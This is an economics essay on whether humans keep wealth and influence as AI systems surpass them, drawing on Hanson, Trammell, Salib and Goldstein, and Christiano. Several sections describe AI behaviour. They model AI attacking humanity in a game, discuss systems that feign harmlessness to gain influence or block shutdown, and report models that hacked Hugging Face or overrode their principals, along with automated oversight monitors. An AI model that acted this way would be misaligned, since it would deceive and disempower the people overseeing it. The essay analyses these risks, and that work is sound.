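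About 40% of American workers were on farms in 1900, compared with less than 2% now. Food became cheap, and since people could eat only so much, they spent the savings on other things. Research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri attributes over three-quarters of such shifts between industries to people wanting different things as they get richer. Drawing on this history, Imas expects that once AI makes manufactured goods very cheap, people will spend more on things like restaurants, education and care, as richer households already do.

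He also has some experimental evidence from a study with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints after being told that either one copy or many existed. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but 21% to the value of an AI-made one. People seem to think of anything AI makes as easy to copy, whatever they are told about the number of copies. But an experiment with prints can't show how much of a rich society's income would go to human workers. Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to say which jobs people would pay to keep human.

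Trammell makes the mathematical case for this optimism in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), before arguing against it. He supposes that people get satisfaction from machine-made goods K and human services L according to this formula:

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only one, yet people spend a growing share of their income on human services as machines produce more. If the quantity of human services (L) stays at 1, that share is 9% when the quantity of machine-made goods (K) is 1, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10. By then people have so many machine-made goods that one more is worth almost nothing to them, and its price has fallen accordingly. Human services such as concerts are still scarce, so nearly all spending goes on them.

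The result depends on people getting tired of machine-made goods, and Trammell doubts that they will, because companies keep inventing new ones. In the interview he imagined a Mongolian of the distant past, who knew only about horses, yurts and yogurt, trying to predict how people would spend their money in a world of advanced machines. The Mongolian might have expected people to get tired of all three and spend the rest on singers. Instead, people bought things the Mongolian had never heard of, and singers still receive a negligible share of income. In the United States, arts, entertainment and recreation together account for about 1.1% of spending, and the wages in that sector for less than 0.6%.

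Imas objects that past customers were mostly too poor to care who made their shirts. A cheap machine-made shirt met a basic need, and demand for work done by people may grow once everyone's basic needs are met. His claim is also weaker than his critics sometimes suggest, since he accepts that the labour share may fall. But Trammell replies convincingly, in the comments on Imas's essay, that today's billionaires choose among today's goods, so their spending can't show what people would buy in a world with thousands of new ones. An American on an ordinary income is far richer than most people in medieval England were, and doesn't spend money the way a medieval lord did.

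Human services also compete for people's time. A person can't spend the same evening at a concert and on machine-made entertainment, so if the machine-made entertainment is much more enjoyable, some people would turn down the concert even if it were free. Forethought gives the example of passengers who prefer a driverless taxi and wouldn't take one with a driver at any price. Some wealthy people also want things they can never have enough of, such as more years of life or money for a cause. They tend to save more, so over time they could own most of the wealth and spend very little of it on human services.

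Even a high labour share wouldn't guarantee most people a living, because a few famous performers could receive most of it. Licensing laws might reserve some ordinary jobs for humans, but Trammell expects such rules to be temporary, since societies that let AI do those jobs would probably outcompete those that don't.

Customers of human workers would also need a source of income. Patel points out that people buy from machines as well as from each other, while machines create no demand for human baristas. Suppose people have £100 in savings and always spend 80% of their money on machine-made goods, and the machines' owners never hire anyone. Human workers receive £20 in the first round of spending, £4 in the second, 80p in the third, and so on. Altogether they earn £25 in wages, and all £100 of the savings ends up with the machines' owners.

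The money comes back to ordinary people only if the owners hire them or they are owners themselves. If a few owners do the hiring, human workers are in much the same position as court musicians, who could live well but only as long as the prince liked music. People without such a patron could still grow food and build houses for each other, as they did before AI, but they would need land. Where AI companies can outbid them for it, whether they can support themselves this way depends on what they already own.

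## Could the less capable keep influence through what they own?

People who can't earn a living can still live on what they own, as many landlords and pensioners do today. Owners also decide what to build, whom to hire and which causes to support, which gives them influence that workers without savings lack. Humans currently own nearly everything, so a more capable class of minds would start with little or nothing. If people could keep that lead, they might go on directing a world in which nobody needed their work.

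### A rich retirement

In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a world in which brain emulations, or "ems", do nearly all the work. Most are copies of fewer than a thousand very productive people. Their numbers grow towards trillions, which pushes their wages down to about the cost of running them, and the economy doubles every month or faster. They crowd into a few dense cities full of hot computer hardware, while humans control most of the rest of the Earth and live comfortably on their investments in the em economy. The ems could easily buy the rest of the planet, but Hanson doesn't expect them to bother as long as their cities have energy, raw materials and cooling.

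In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson said that humans would have to retire quickly but would be rich "collectively". Many people could still be poor, and Hanson warned that those without assets, insurance or charity could starve. He advised everyone to get assets or insurance in advance, because the change might take only five years once it began. Trammell and Ho also warn in *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026) that people with few savings when AGI arrives could be unable to support themselves afterwards.

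Hanson expected ems within about a century, and thought ordinary software would need two to four centuries to do almost all jobs. The software estimate now looks much too long. But his argument about retirement doesn't depend on which comes first, because either way people would have to live on something other than their work.

Bryan Caplan, another economist, thinks Hanson makes the humans in this story sound weaker than they are. In a 2016 exchange on Econlib, Caplan wrote that ems would dominate people no more than rank-and-file workers dominate shareholders. General Motors' majority shareholders don't assemble cars, and nobody considers them unfortunate for it. Hanson agreed that humans could own most of the em world "for a while" and so direct how it spent its spare resources.

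Saving can even increase a person's influence. Hanson notes that for most of history, investments have grown faster than the economy, so a patient saver could have a larger share of the future than of the present. This works only if the saver can control how heirs or trustees eventually spend the money, the saver's wealth keeps pace with everyone else's, and the other owners respect the saver's claim.

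### How long would the share last?

Suppose that humans own 99% of all wealth and other owners have 1%. Everyone earns 30% a year. The other owners reinvest everything, while humans spend enough that their wealth grows by 25%. The ratio between the two fortunes then shifts by a factor of 1.30 ÷ 1.25, or 1.04, every year. The time until they are equal is:

years = ln(99 ÷ 1) ÷ ln(1.30 ÷ 1.25) ≈ 117

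If human wealth grows by only 20% a year, the fortunes are equal after about 57 years.

| Years from the start | Human share if human wealth grows 25% a year | Human share if it grows 20% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 50 | 93% | 64% |
| 100 | 66% | 3% |
| 150 | 22% | 0.06% |
| 200 | 4% | 0.001% |

At 25% a year, people's wealth multiplies about 200 billion times in 117 years, so their share of all wealth could fall by 50 percentage points even as they get richer every year. The shift could also happen much faster. In an economy like Hanson's, which doubles every month, these growth rates might be monthly rather than yearly, and the shift would then take 117 months, or just under ten years.

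The loss isn't inevitable, because it comes from spending more as wealth grows. Humans in the example spend about 5% of their wealth each year. If they instead kept their spending at the first year's amount and reinvested the rest, their share would settle at about 98.8%, because that fixed amount would soon be trivial compared with their growing fortune. But no one could make eight billion people do this, and most would see little point in owning a vast fortune they never used.

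Humanity as a whole might keep its share of wealth even if most people lost theirs, because some people would save and invest much more than others. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, revive Thomas Piketty's argument that the rich pull ahead because they save more and earn higher returns. They think he was probably wrong about the past, when more machines made workers relatively scarce and raised their wages, but is probably right about a future in which machines can operate without workers. In Patel's summary of the essay, the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors end up controlling all the galaxies.

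Those descendants might be human, so humans would keep influence in a narrow sense, but their poorer relatives would have little say. Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, an interview with Trammell, adds that inheritance and family dynasties would become far more important once people could no longer work their way up.

Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) replies that this argument treats several separate questions as one, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and whether some investors earn higher returns. Differences in returns matter a great deal here, because if all owners earned the same returns and saved at the same rate, their shares of wealth would never change, regardless of who was more intelligent. The owners most likely to increase their share are those who want wealth for its own sake, a possibility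 that Patel raised with Trammell and Imas. An AI system built to maximise a fund's value might be such an owner if the law let it keep the money, and its only living expense would be its computers.

### Investing against better investors

More capable minds might also earn higher returns, partly at other investors' expense. Suppose the stock market returns 30% in a year. People who hold a slice of every company, as index funds do, get 30% before fees. Everyone else must also average 30%, because together they hold the rest of the market. If AI traders manage half of the remaining money and make 35%, the people managing the other half make 25%.

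People can therefore protect themselves by trading rarely, which gives better-informed traders few chances to profit at their expense. They don't need to know what any company is worth, since the traders who do know have already moved the prices. Many investors with no special skill invest this way today, and it would still work against traders far more intelligent than any human fund manager.

But an index fund holds only the companies that its managers can buy. If the founders and early backers of the best AI companies keep them private, outsiders miss the years of fastest growth and can buy in only when the insiders, who know more about the company, choose to sell. Trammell's Forethought interview describes private ownership of returns as already concentrating wealth. Land, energy contracts and the rights to new inventions may never be sold on a public market.

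Passive investing also protects wealth better than it protects influence. People who hold index funds don't choose which companies to back, and the funds' managers usually vote on their behalf. If most humans invested this way, they could own half the economy and still have little effect on what it produced, unless they gave the managers instructions and could tell whether the managers followed them.

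Getting richer in absolute terms also doesn't make up for a falling share when the thing people want is scarce. In the blog post *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010), Hanson says he thinks modest savings would be enough to keep many of your descendants alive if their property rights were secure. But richer people's descendants may outbid yours for a house with a sea view, even if yours can afford more of everything else. Influence is more like the sea view than like food. A shareholder who wants to replace a company's directors needs more votes than the other side, and becoming ten times richer doesn't make her vote count for more.

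### Would more capable owners respect the property?

People's savings are useful only if others honour the deeds, shares and contracts that represent them. Hanson argues that more capable minds would do so because they would need the same laws for dealing with each other. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers, he recommends strict enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts, through which older generations save for their later years and pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. He reasons that if courts had enforced these contracts for long enough, breaking them would cast doubt on all other contracts, on which the whole economy would depend. He considers this easier than Chalmers's ideal of proving that AI systems, and every system they go on to build, will always have benign values.

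In a simple example, ten AI companies own 9 units of wealth each and humans own 10 in total. Six of the companies could together seize everything humans have and gain about 1.7 units each. But everyone would then know that a majority can rob a minority and get away with it. If this raised a company's chance of someday losing its own 9 units by more than about 19 percentage points, its expected loss would exceed its gain. Planning the seizure would also be risky, because any company that heard of it could warn the others and join them in punishing the plotters. These risks could deter the companies even if they didn't care about humans at all.

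This argument stops holding if one company, or one large group of copies that want the same thing, becomes stronger than all the others combined, since nobody could then punish it. It also fails if the companies regard humans as a special case, because a company could then see humans robbed without learning anything about its own chances of being next. American settlers, for example, could rely on their own title deeds throughout the decades when Congress was breaking up Native land. Hanson sees this danger and wants humans and robots to live intermingled under the same institutions, with as few formal differences as possible, so that many alliances would include both.

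His other comparison is with pensioners. He writes that ems might leave humans in peace, "just as we rarely kill our retirees and take their stuff." Workers have reason to protect retirees because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Ems would have a similar motive if, as Hanson expects, their minds become inflexible after a century or two of experienced working time and they then retire to a slower life. He thinks these retired ems would be allies for humans. AI systems whose owners replace them with newer versions would not have the motive of protecting their own retirement.

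Caplan objected that even a small risk would add up. If each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, he calculated, the chance would be around 40% in a single human year, because ems live through millennia in that time. His figure implies about 100 generations a year. At Hanson's typical em speed, a thousand times human speed, a year would contain 40 generations of 25 years each. The risk would then be 18% in one year and about 45% within three.

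The 0.5% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that every generation is equally tempted. A legal system might become harder to overturn as it ages. But Hanson didn't dispute the arithmetic. He replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what would follow the em era, which might last a year or two.

Such minds might also not want law at all. The abstract of a University of Oxford lecture, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), explains the value of law by human weaknesses. People can't retain or process much information, they have biases and favourites, and large numbers of them struggle to coordinate without rules. Minds without these weaknesses would have less reason to govern themselves by general rules, and might do better by judging each case separately.

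This explanation leaves out some of what law does. Two brilliant traders who don't trust each other still need a way to make their promises binding, however much information they can process, so they would probably keep some means of enforcement. But Hanson's hope requires them to enforce contracts generally, including those with humans. If they could judge each contract on its merits, and could all see why breaking contracts with humans threatened nobody else, the wider breakdown that he relies on to deter them might never start.

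A majority could also impoverish people without breaking any contract, by changing the law. One reader of *Chalmers Reply #2* imagined 100 trillion AI minds voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. In time, anyone who wanted to breathe would have to buy oxygen at the market price. The same reader pointed out that hyperinflation could wipe out all inherited wealth.

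### Salib and Goldstein's game

Hanson assumes ems already take part in the legal system, but today's AI systems can't own anything or enforce a contract, and their developers may switch them off or retrain them at will. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that this arrangement is dangerous for humans, and that AI systems should have the right to hold property, make contracts and sue for damages.

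Salib and Goldstein consider AI systems that can plan, want somewhat different things from their owners, and have a real but uncertain chance of winning a conflict. A company gains by replacing such a system with a more obedient one, so the system has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to act before it does. Salib and Goldstein treat humanity and AI as two players who can each "attack", meaning try to disempower the other side permanently, or "ignore" it.

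| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans ignore AI, it gets a payoff of 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. So attacking is better for AI whatever humans do, and it is also better for humans whatever AI does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side's best choice is to attack, but they then get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each they would get if neither attacked.

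A promise not to delete AI systems would not reliably solve the problem. Suppose that people can still make a system work for them but must treat it better, so that it gets 1,500 by obeying and they get 3,500. The system prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from a fight, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the system alone. But if the payoff from a one-sided attack were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such bargain would exist, because people would have to give the system at least 1,000 to keep it from fighting and would be left with less than 3,000. And since people give something up with every concession, AI systems would have reason to expect them to take it back.

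Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. A company might let an AI system use some of the company's computers for the AI's own purposes in return for a vaccine. Courts could enforce this deal, but not a treaty against mutual destruction, because no court would survive a breach. In the model, each deal gives each side 3 points, and either side can end the game by attacking. After 1,667 deals, each side has more than 5,000 points, so a player who expects the trade to continue does better by not attacking.

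Attacking is still the best reply to an attack, though. Both peace and war are stable outcomes in this game, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant the rights early, while AI systems are still weak, as a sign of good faith that requires a sacrifice.

There is also evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings come from groups that had much the same abilities and could still hurt each other.

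In another of their examples, however, the damage to other contracts that Hanson expects to deter expropriation didn't stop it. The Portuguese Inquisition targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent, confiscated their assets and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants grew reluctant to do business with Portugal, since they couldn't recover a loan once the borrower was in prison. The Inquisition continued anyway, keeping the assets while merchants in general bore the cost.

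### When the weaker side has less to offer

The result of the game depends on how much the players care about later deals. Salib and Goldstein leave this out and say that including it would only mean that more deals were necessary. That is true only for very patient players. If a player values each deal slightly less than the one before, all future trade together is worth:

value of trading for ever = 3 ÷ fraction lost per deal

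A player that discounts each successive deal by a further 0.1% values endless trade at 3,000 points, less than the 5,000 it could get by attacking today. Trade is worth more only if the discount is below 0.06% per deal. The payoffs are illustrative, and a larger gain from each deal would raise that limit but not remove it.

Under the same formula, endless trade is again worth only 3,000 to a perfectly patient player if the weaker side has 0.1% less to offer each time. So even a stronger side that cares about the distant future may prefer to attack if it expects to need the weaker side less and less.

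Salib and Goldstein argue that the gains could grow instead, for the same reason that Noah Smith's human doctor stays employed. They imagine an AI system whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It pays people to look after its servers so it can use its scarce computer chips to find primes. The better it gets at finding primes, the more it gains by hiring people.

This works if the system gets better at finding primes but not at repairs. Suppose an hour of human repair work frees one unit of computing, which finds 100 primes. If the system becomes ten times better at finding primes, the hour is worth 1,000 primes. But if it also learns to control repair robots with a hundredth of the computing, the hour frees only 0.01 units and is worth 10 primes, a tenth of its original value, even though the system is far more productive. The same cap limits wages when employers can use compute instead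 of people.

Salib and Goldstein accept that trade breaks down if energy is the scarce resource, because people need it too and the AI system would do better to "let humans starve in the dark". They suggest that a powerful system might solve the shortage by helping to build fusion reactors. They also accept that people could sell land and computers to AI systems for a long time, but would have only their labour left to offer once they had sold everything.

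In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib told Filan that the model doesn't apply to a system with nothing to fear. The model also sets an attacker's total at 5,000 whenever the attack comes, as though the profits from earlier trade disappeared. A real attacker might keep them, so its best plan could be to trade for as long as trade was worthwhile, use the profits to grow stronger, and attack when people had little left to sell. To address this danger, Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems keep their property rights only if they didn't buy weapons or political influence, or improve themselves without supervision. People could also make an attack less worthwhile, for instance with a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency.

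Even a lasting peace might leave people with much less than they own now. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has a 50% chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. If AI instead has a 95% chance of winning, it can expect 76% from a war and humans can expect 4%. Peace is still better for both, but only if humans accept between 4% and 24%. If humans owned 90% of everything, AI would gain by fighting unless they gave most of it up.

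AI property rights would also speed up the shift in wealth. While AI systems are property, their earnings belong to people or companies. Once they can own things, they can become the investors who reinvest everything, which would make it harder for people to keep their share. Granting these rights may still be better if the alternative is war, but human owners would then depend even more on the goodwill or self-interest of the AI systems overtaking them.

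### The end of the samurai stipends

Under the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's samurai families received hereditary stipends, usually measured in rice, in return for military service. This income looked as safe as any investment, as many families had drawn it for more than two mostly peaceful centuries. After the Meiji Restoration of 1868, the new government abolished the feudal domains and took over the payments, which used up a large part of its revenue.

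In 1873 Japan's Meiji government introduced conscription and so no longer needed a hereditary class of soldiers. The same year it began offering samurai cash and bonds in exchange for their stipends, and in 1876 it made the exchange compulsory. For many families the interest on the bonds was well below the old stipend, and inflation soon reduced its value further. The government also banned most samurai from wearing their swords in public.

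The officials who did this were mostly samurai themselves, and they paid compensation. Some former samurai prospered as officers, civil servants or bankers, which they could do because they were as capable as the people around them. Less capable owners would have no new career to turn to, and their rulers might never have been in their position.

A stipend was also a promise by the state, which made it easier to cancel than a family's ownership of a field it farms itself. Shares, bonds and pensions are promises too. Hanson's retired humans would hold such claims, while the ems lived in the cities and ran the machines that gave the claims their value. The samurai at least still had weapons and knew how to use them, but when thousands of them rebelled in Satsuma in 1877, the government defeated them with an army that relied heavily on conscripts.

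## Can the less capable direct agents more capable than themselves?

Most shareholders couldn't run the companies they own, so they rely on managers who can. People rely on surgeons and lawyers in much the same way. If humans could direct AI systems like this, they might lose their jobs and understand little of how the economy worked, but still get most of what they wanted from it. Delegation lets people get things done that they couldn't do themselves, although according to the argument from inferiority, they lose control by handing decisions to more competent systems. Delegation works well as long as the agent doesn't keep too much for itself or use its position for other purposes.

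### What an agent can keep

Economists call the party who delegates a task the principal and the party who carries it out the agent. Suppose a landowner wants a well that is worth 100 to her. Digging it will cost the contractor either 20 or 50, with equal probability, depending on how well his equipment suits the job. Only he knows which. She makes him a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

If she offers 50, he always accepts, and she gains 50. If she offers 20, he accepts only when his cost is 20, so she gains 80 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 40. She therefore does best to offer 50, and a contractor whose cost is 20 keeps 30, which economists call an agency rent. If she knew his cost, she would gain 65 on average, so not knowing it costs her 15.

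That loss doesn't depend on how clever the contractor is. He already makes the best use of what he knows, so a genius with the same equipment would also keep 30. The loss is limited by how much he knows that she doesn't, and competition can shrink it. Suppose ten contractors bid, each with an even chance of a low cost, and she pays the lowest bidder the second-lowest bid, which gives nobody a reason to exaggerate their costs. At least two of them will have low costs about 99% of the time, so she almost always pays 20. But if they secretly agree to bid 50, she gains no more than with one contractor.

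If better equipment cuts the cost in the earlier single-contractor example from 20 to 5 when it is at its lower level, the landowner still does best to offer 50 and gain 50, because an offer of 5 would bring her only 47.5 on average. The contractor's average gain rises from 15 to 22.5, and his share of their combined gain rises from 23% to 31%. She loses nothing by hiring a more capable contractor, but over many jobs his gains accumulate faster than before while hers accumulate at the same rate.

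### Christiano's worry and Hanson's reply

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano worried about people delegating more and more to AI systems that were good at reaching measurable goals. Such systems can try a huge number of strategies and keep whatever works, but only if somebody can quickly measure the result. It's easier to count reported crimes than to find out how many crimes took place, so an automated police force might lower the count by discouraging complaints and hiding its failures. Investors who wanted to change the world might end up with advisers who only convinced them that they were. People would notice such problems and choose better measures for a while, until that task also became too complicated for them.

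Christiano also thought that training might produce some systems that wanted influence for its own sake. They would be hard to detect, because their best way to gain influence early on would be to do their jobs well and seem harmless. He did not know how common they would be, but he found it very plausible that some would emerge by default.

Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), on his blog Overcoming Bias, that Christiano's argument didn't fit what economists know about agents. He found it plausible that losses would grow in proportion to what agents do for us, so that if they did twice as much, we would get about twice the benefit and lose about twice as much to them. He read Christiano's argument as requiring losses to grow so much faster than benefits that people ended up worse off than with less capable agents, and he knew of nothing in the large literature on agency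 to support that.

Economists have found that agents are harder to manage when, among other things, their actions are hidden, their results are noisy, they are hard to replace, or they can easily coordinate with each other. Hanson pointed out that intelligence isn't on the list. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and therefore "infinitely smart", yet they typically find only modest losses. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch looking for people to manage the kingdom, and suspected that the child would be better off if the candidates were more capable.

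Hanson said that smarter agents are no more troublesome "all else equal", but all else would probably not be equal if agents became much more capable than their principals. A principal who can't follow what an agent is doing faces more hidden actions, even if the agent publishes everything. A system that outperforms all its rivals is hard to replace, and copies of one system may coordinate easily. Hanson's list therefore gives some reasons to expect larger losses as the gap widens, though it can't show how much larger.

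### What the economic models leave out

Carlier and Davidson (2020) examined the dispute in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* and asked Christiano whether his story required enormous agency rents. He said it didn't. He thought ordinary rents could make AI systems rich as a group, and that people would still be better off in absolute terms unless a conflict followed. He compared this to China's rise, which makes Americans richer but also gives them a competitor. Similarly, the landowner's contractor costs her nothing extra as he improves, but he may one day bid against her for land.

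So Hanson and Christiano disagreed less about the size of the rents than they seemed to. Christiano was mainly worried about what AI systems would do with the rents, and agency theory doesn't cover how agents spend what they earn. It also matters whether AI systems can keep what they earn, since a system that runs for years might hold on to computing time, passwords or useful contacts, but software that its owner wipes after every job can't save anything.

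Carlier and Davidson also examined the models behind Hanson's argument. After an extensive search and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Economists more often study the reverse, such as companies that exploit their customers' mistakes. The microeconomist Takuro Yamashita told them that researchers could build models with a weaker principal but mostly hadn't, because they were asking other questions. This considerably weakens Hanson's point about infinitely smart agents, because their principals were usually infinitely smart too, leaving no gap in intelligence.

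In most of these models, the principal also knows everything the agent could do. Daniel Garrett, another microeconomist they consulted, imagined someone who pays an agent to reduce carbon dioxide and thinks the only method is to capture and store it. If the agent knows of a chemical reaction that would also reduce carbon dioxide but indirectly kill everyone, she could be paying it to use that reaction. Garrett suggested that economists may have given such cases little attention because the conclusion is so obvious. He warned against taking this lack of attention as proof that such cases can't happen.

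The same problem can arise with the well. Suppose the contractor might poison the groundwater, the landowner wouldn't find out until too late, and the damage would cost her 1,000. At a price of 50, hiring him is worthwhile only if the chance of poisoning is below 5%. The 30 he may keep as rent hardly matters in comparison. But the model doesn't provide that probability, which is why Carlier and Davidson doubt that more models of this kind would help. People disagree about whether they would foresee the catastrophic action, and an economist has to assume an answer before calculating anything.

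Economists also usually assume that courts will enforce whatever the two sides agree, but even an enforceable agreement can't cover everything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), give the example of a contract for a crop of peas that doesn't specify what happens if the peas are rotten. A human farmer knows without being told that rotten peas are unacceptable, and a judge would agree. An agent that can think of many more ways to fulfil a contract will also find more that nobody thought to exclude.

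The law deals with this partly through broad duties. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on the common law of agency and economic theory to analyse AI agents. Under agency law, a human agent generally owes the principal loyalty, so a broker can't excuse a betrayal by pointing out that the contract didn't mention it. But somebody has to notice the betrayal and explain it to a judge before a court can enforce this duty by taking away the broker's money, licence or freedom.

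Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected to Hanson that courts and police might be unable to hold advanced AI systems to their agreements. Carlier and Davidson replied that people would promptly notice breaches and stop using the systems, so contracts would be enforceable wherever people still used AI. This reply seems to overlook that a system that wanted to keep its position would have every reason to honour its agreements until it could safely break them. People might also be unable to stop using the systems. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI workers. By then people would have no other workforce, and the AI workers could prevent them from undoing the change.

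There is a little evidence on both sides. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026) that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. People noticed the problem and stopped, at least for a time, but noticing and stopping would be harder with an adviser who had quietly misled its clients for years and become indispensable to them. A break-in leaves a victim who complains, and OpenAI could still manage without the paused training.

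An early experiment found that AI agents can conflict with their principals even without wages or greed. In 2023, Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson gave a simple online shopping task to agents based on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4. Agents based on both models overrode what their principals wanted. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour more to what each side knew, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training. Both models are now out of date, and two are too few to show how such conflicts change with capability.

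### The eight-year-old heir

Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, offered a darker version of Hanson's child ruler in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours. She imagined an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and, with no adult looking out for him, has to choose someone to run it and keep it safe until he grows up. In the passage that AI Impacts quotes, Cotra says interviews, work trials and references may not help him, because an adult who wants the company for himself can behave as well in them as one who cares about the boy.

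Suppose that half of 100 applicants are trustworthy and always pass the heir's test. If the test catches 80% of the others, 60 people pass and 50 of them are trustworthy, so he has an 83% chance of choosing well. If the others are clever enough that the test catches only 10% of them, 95 people pass and his chance falls to 53%, compared with 50% if he chose at random. A harder test helps only if it is more difficult for the untrustworthy applicants than for the trustworthy ones.

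Hanson's king and Cotra's heir are only four years apart in age, but the king has nobles who envy the chief minister, priests who keep records, and neighbours who would hear about a coup, while the heir has only the applicants. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many other capable parties would be around to help the weaker principal, and the child's own ability matters less than either story suggests.

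People are also better placed than the heir in some ways. Developers can put the same system through a thousand different work trials, erasing its memory each time, which the heir can't do with an applicant. They also train their systems, while he had no part in the applicants' upbringing. But training by reward shapes what a system does when people are judging it, and they judge it by what they can see. If they reward a convincing report more than an honest admission of failure, they may teach the system to write convincing reports.

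### Regents, officials and managers

Edward V of England was twelve, like Hanson's imaginary ruler, when he inherited the throne in April 1483. His uncle Richard, Duke of Gloucester, took charge as protector, arrested or executed the boy's main supporters, and was king himself by July. Edward and his younger brother disappeared in the Tower of London.

Other child kings did much better. Henry VI was nine months old when he inherited the same throne in 1422. His uncle Humphrey, also a Duke of Gloucester, wanted to rule as regent, but the other lords gave him only the title of protector and left most of the power with a council that included his rivals. Henry reached adulthood as king and lost the throne only later, after governing badly. In France, Cardinal Mazarin ran the government for most of Louis XIV's youth and left a fortune of about 35 million livres when he died in 1661. That was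 a very large agency rent, but Louis took over a working state and ruled it himself for another 54 years.

Rival nobles protected Henry, and so did the fact that a regency ends when the child grows up. A regent who steals too much may have to answer to an adult king, as Mazarin's finance minister Nicolas Fouquet did when Louis had him arrested. But a fixed end can also provoke a coup. Edward's coronation, planned for June 1483, would probably have ended Richard's protectorate, so Richard had to act quickly or risk losing his position to the boy's relatives. Unlike child kings, humans can't expect to become the equals of much more capable AI systems unless they find a way to improve their own minds.

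These cases can't show how often regents betray children. Nobles and generals deposed plenty of adult kings too, so a fair test would compare how often child and adult rulers lost their thrones.

Officials have rarely overthrown the politicians they serve, but they can still frustrate them. The German sociologist Max Weber wrote in *Economy and Society*, published after he died in 1920, that a political master is a dilettante compared with the trained official, who is an expert. Officials know the files, and they protect this advantage by keeping much of their knowledge secret. Weber gave the example of Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose officials ignored his decrees to abolish serfdom because they saw them as an amateur's passing ideas. Weber considered an absolute monarch in some ways more helpless than other rulers. A parliament can question officials in public, and he wanted German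 parliamentary committees to be able to examine their records.

Weber also saw that officials will serve almost anyone who controls the top posts, even an occupying army. They live on salaries and don't own their offices, and a minister who distrusts one expert can ask another. These arrangements keep most officials obedient in large matters, though a minister who can only choose between options his officials drafted may have less influence than he thinks.

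A company may have millions of shareholders, and few of them read its accounts, so they depend on auditors, courts and investors who profit from finding fraud. At Enron, an American energy company, managers hid debts in many partnerships while the auditors approved the accounts. Short sellers, who make money when a share price falls, were among the first to see the problem. The share price fell from about $90 in 2000 to less than $1 by the end of 2001, and several executives later went to prison.

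Enron's shareholders got little of their money back, but the law limited their losses to what they had invested. Someone with 1% of her savings in Enron could lose only that 1%. Humanity can't spread its risk this way if the same few AI systems run most of the economy, because one failure could affect everything at once.

None of these principals understood the agent's work as well as the agent did. But other people who did understand it monitored him, and they were usually about as capable as he was and had their own reasons to expose him. If AI systems became much more capable than humans, only other AI systems could monitor them this way. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano argued that whoever tries to suppress influence-seeking systems has to understand more than those systems do, so the monitors would need to be automated too, and some of them might also seek influence.

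The arrangement can still work. Short sellers are in it for the money, but shareholders can benefit without trusting them, as long as the short sellers and the managers want different things. AI Impacts suggests that people could let AI systems compete for their trust, which relies on a similar rivalry. This would fail if the systems found it more profitable to divide the gains among themselves, as the ten contractors could by all bidding 50.

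### How much have AI companies delegated?

AI companies have already delegated much of the work of building better AI. *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for fully autonomous work. "Leads" is Anthropic's name for level 4, at which AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3, AI does large pieces of a task under close direction, and more than 90% of the work was at that level or higher. None of the measured work had reached level 5.

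Claude also helped produce these ratings. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model judged how automated it was. The figure may still be right, but an owner would normally want someone other than the manager to check how much the manager does.

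About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. Another system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which go to people. The human supervisors therefore depend heavily on how well the automated systems choose what to show them.

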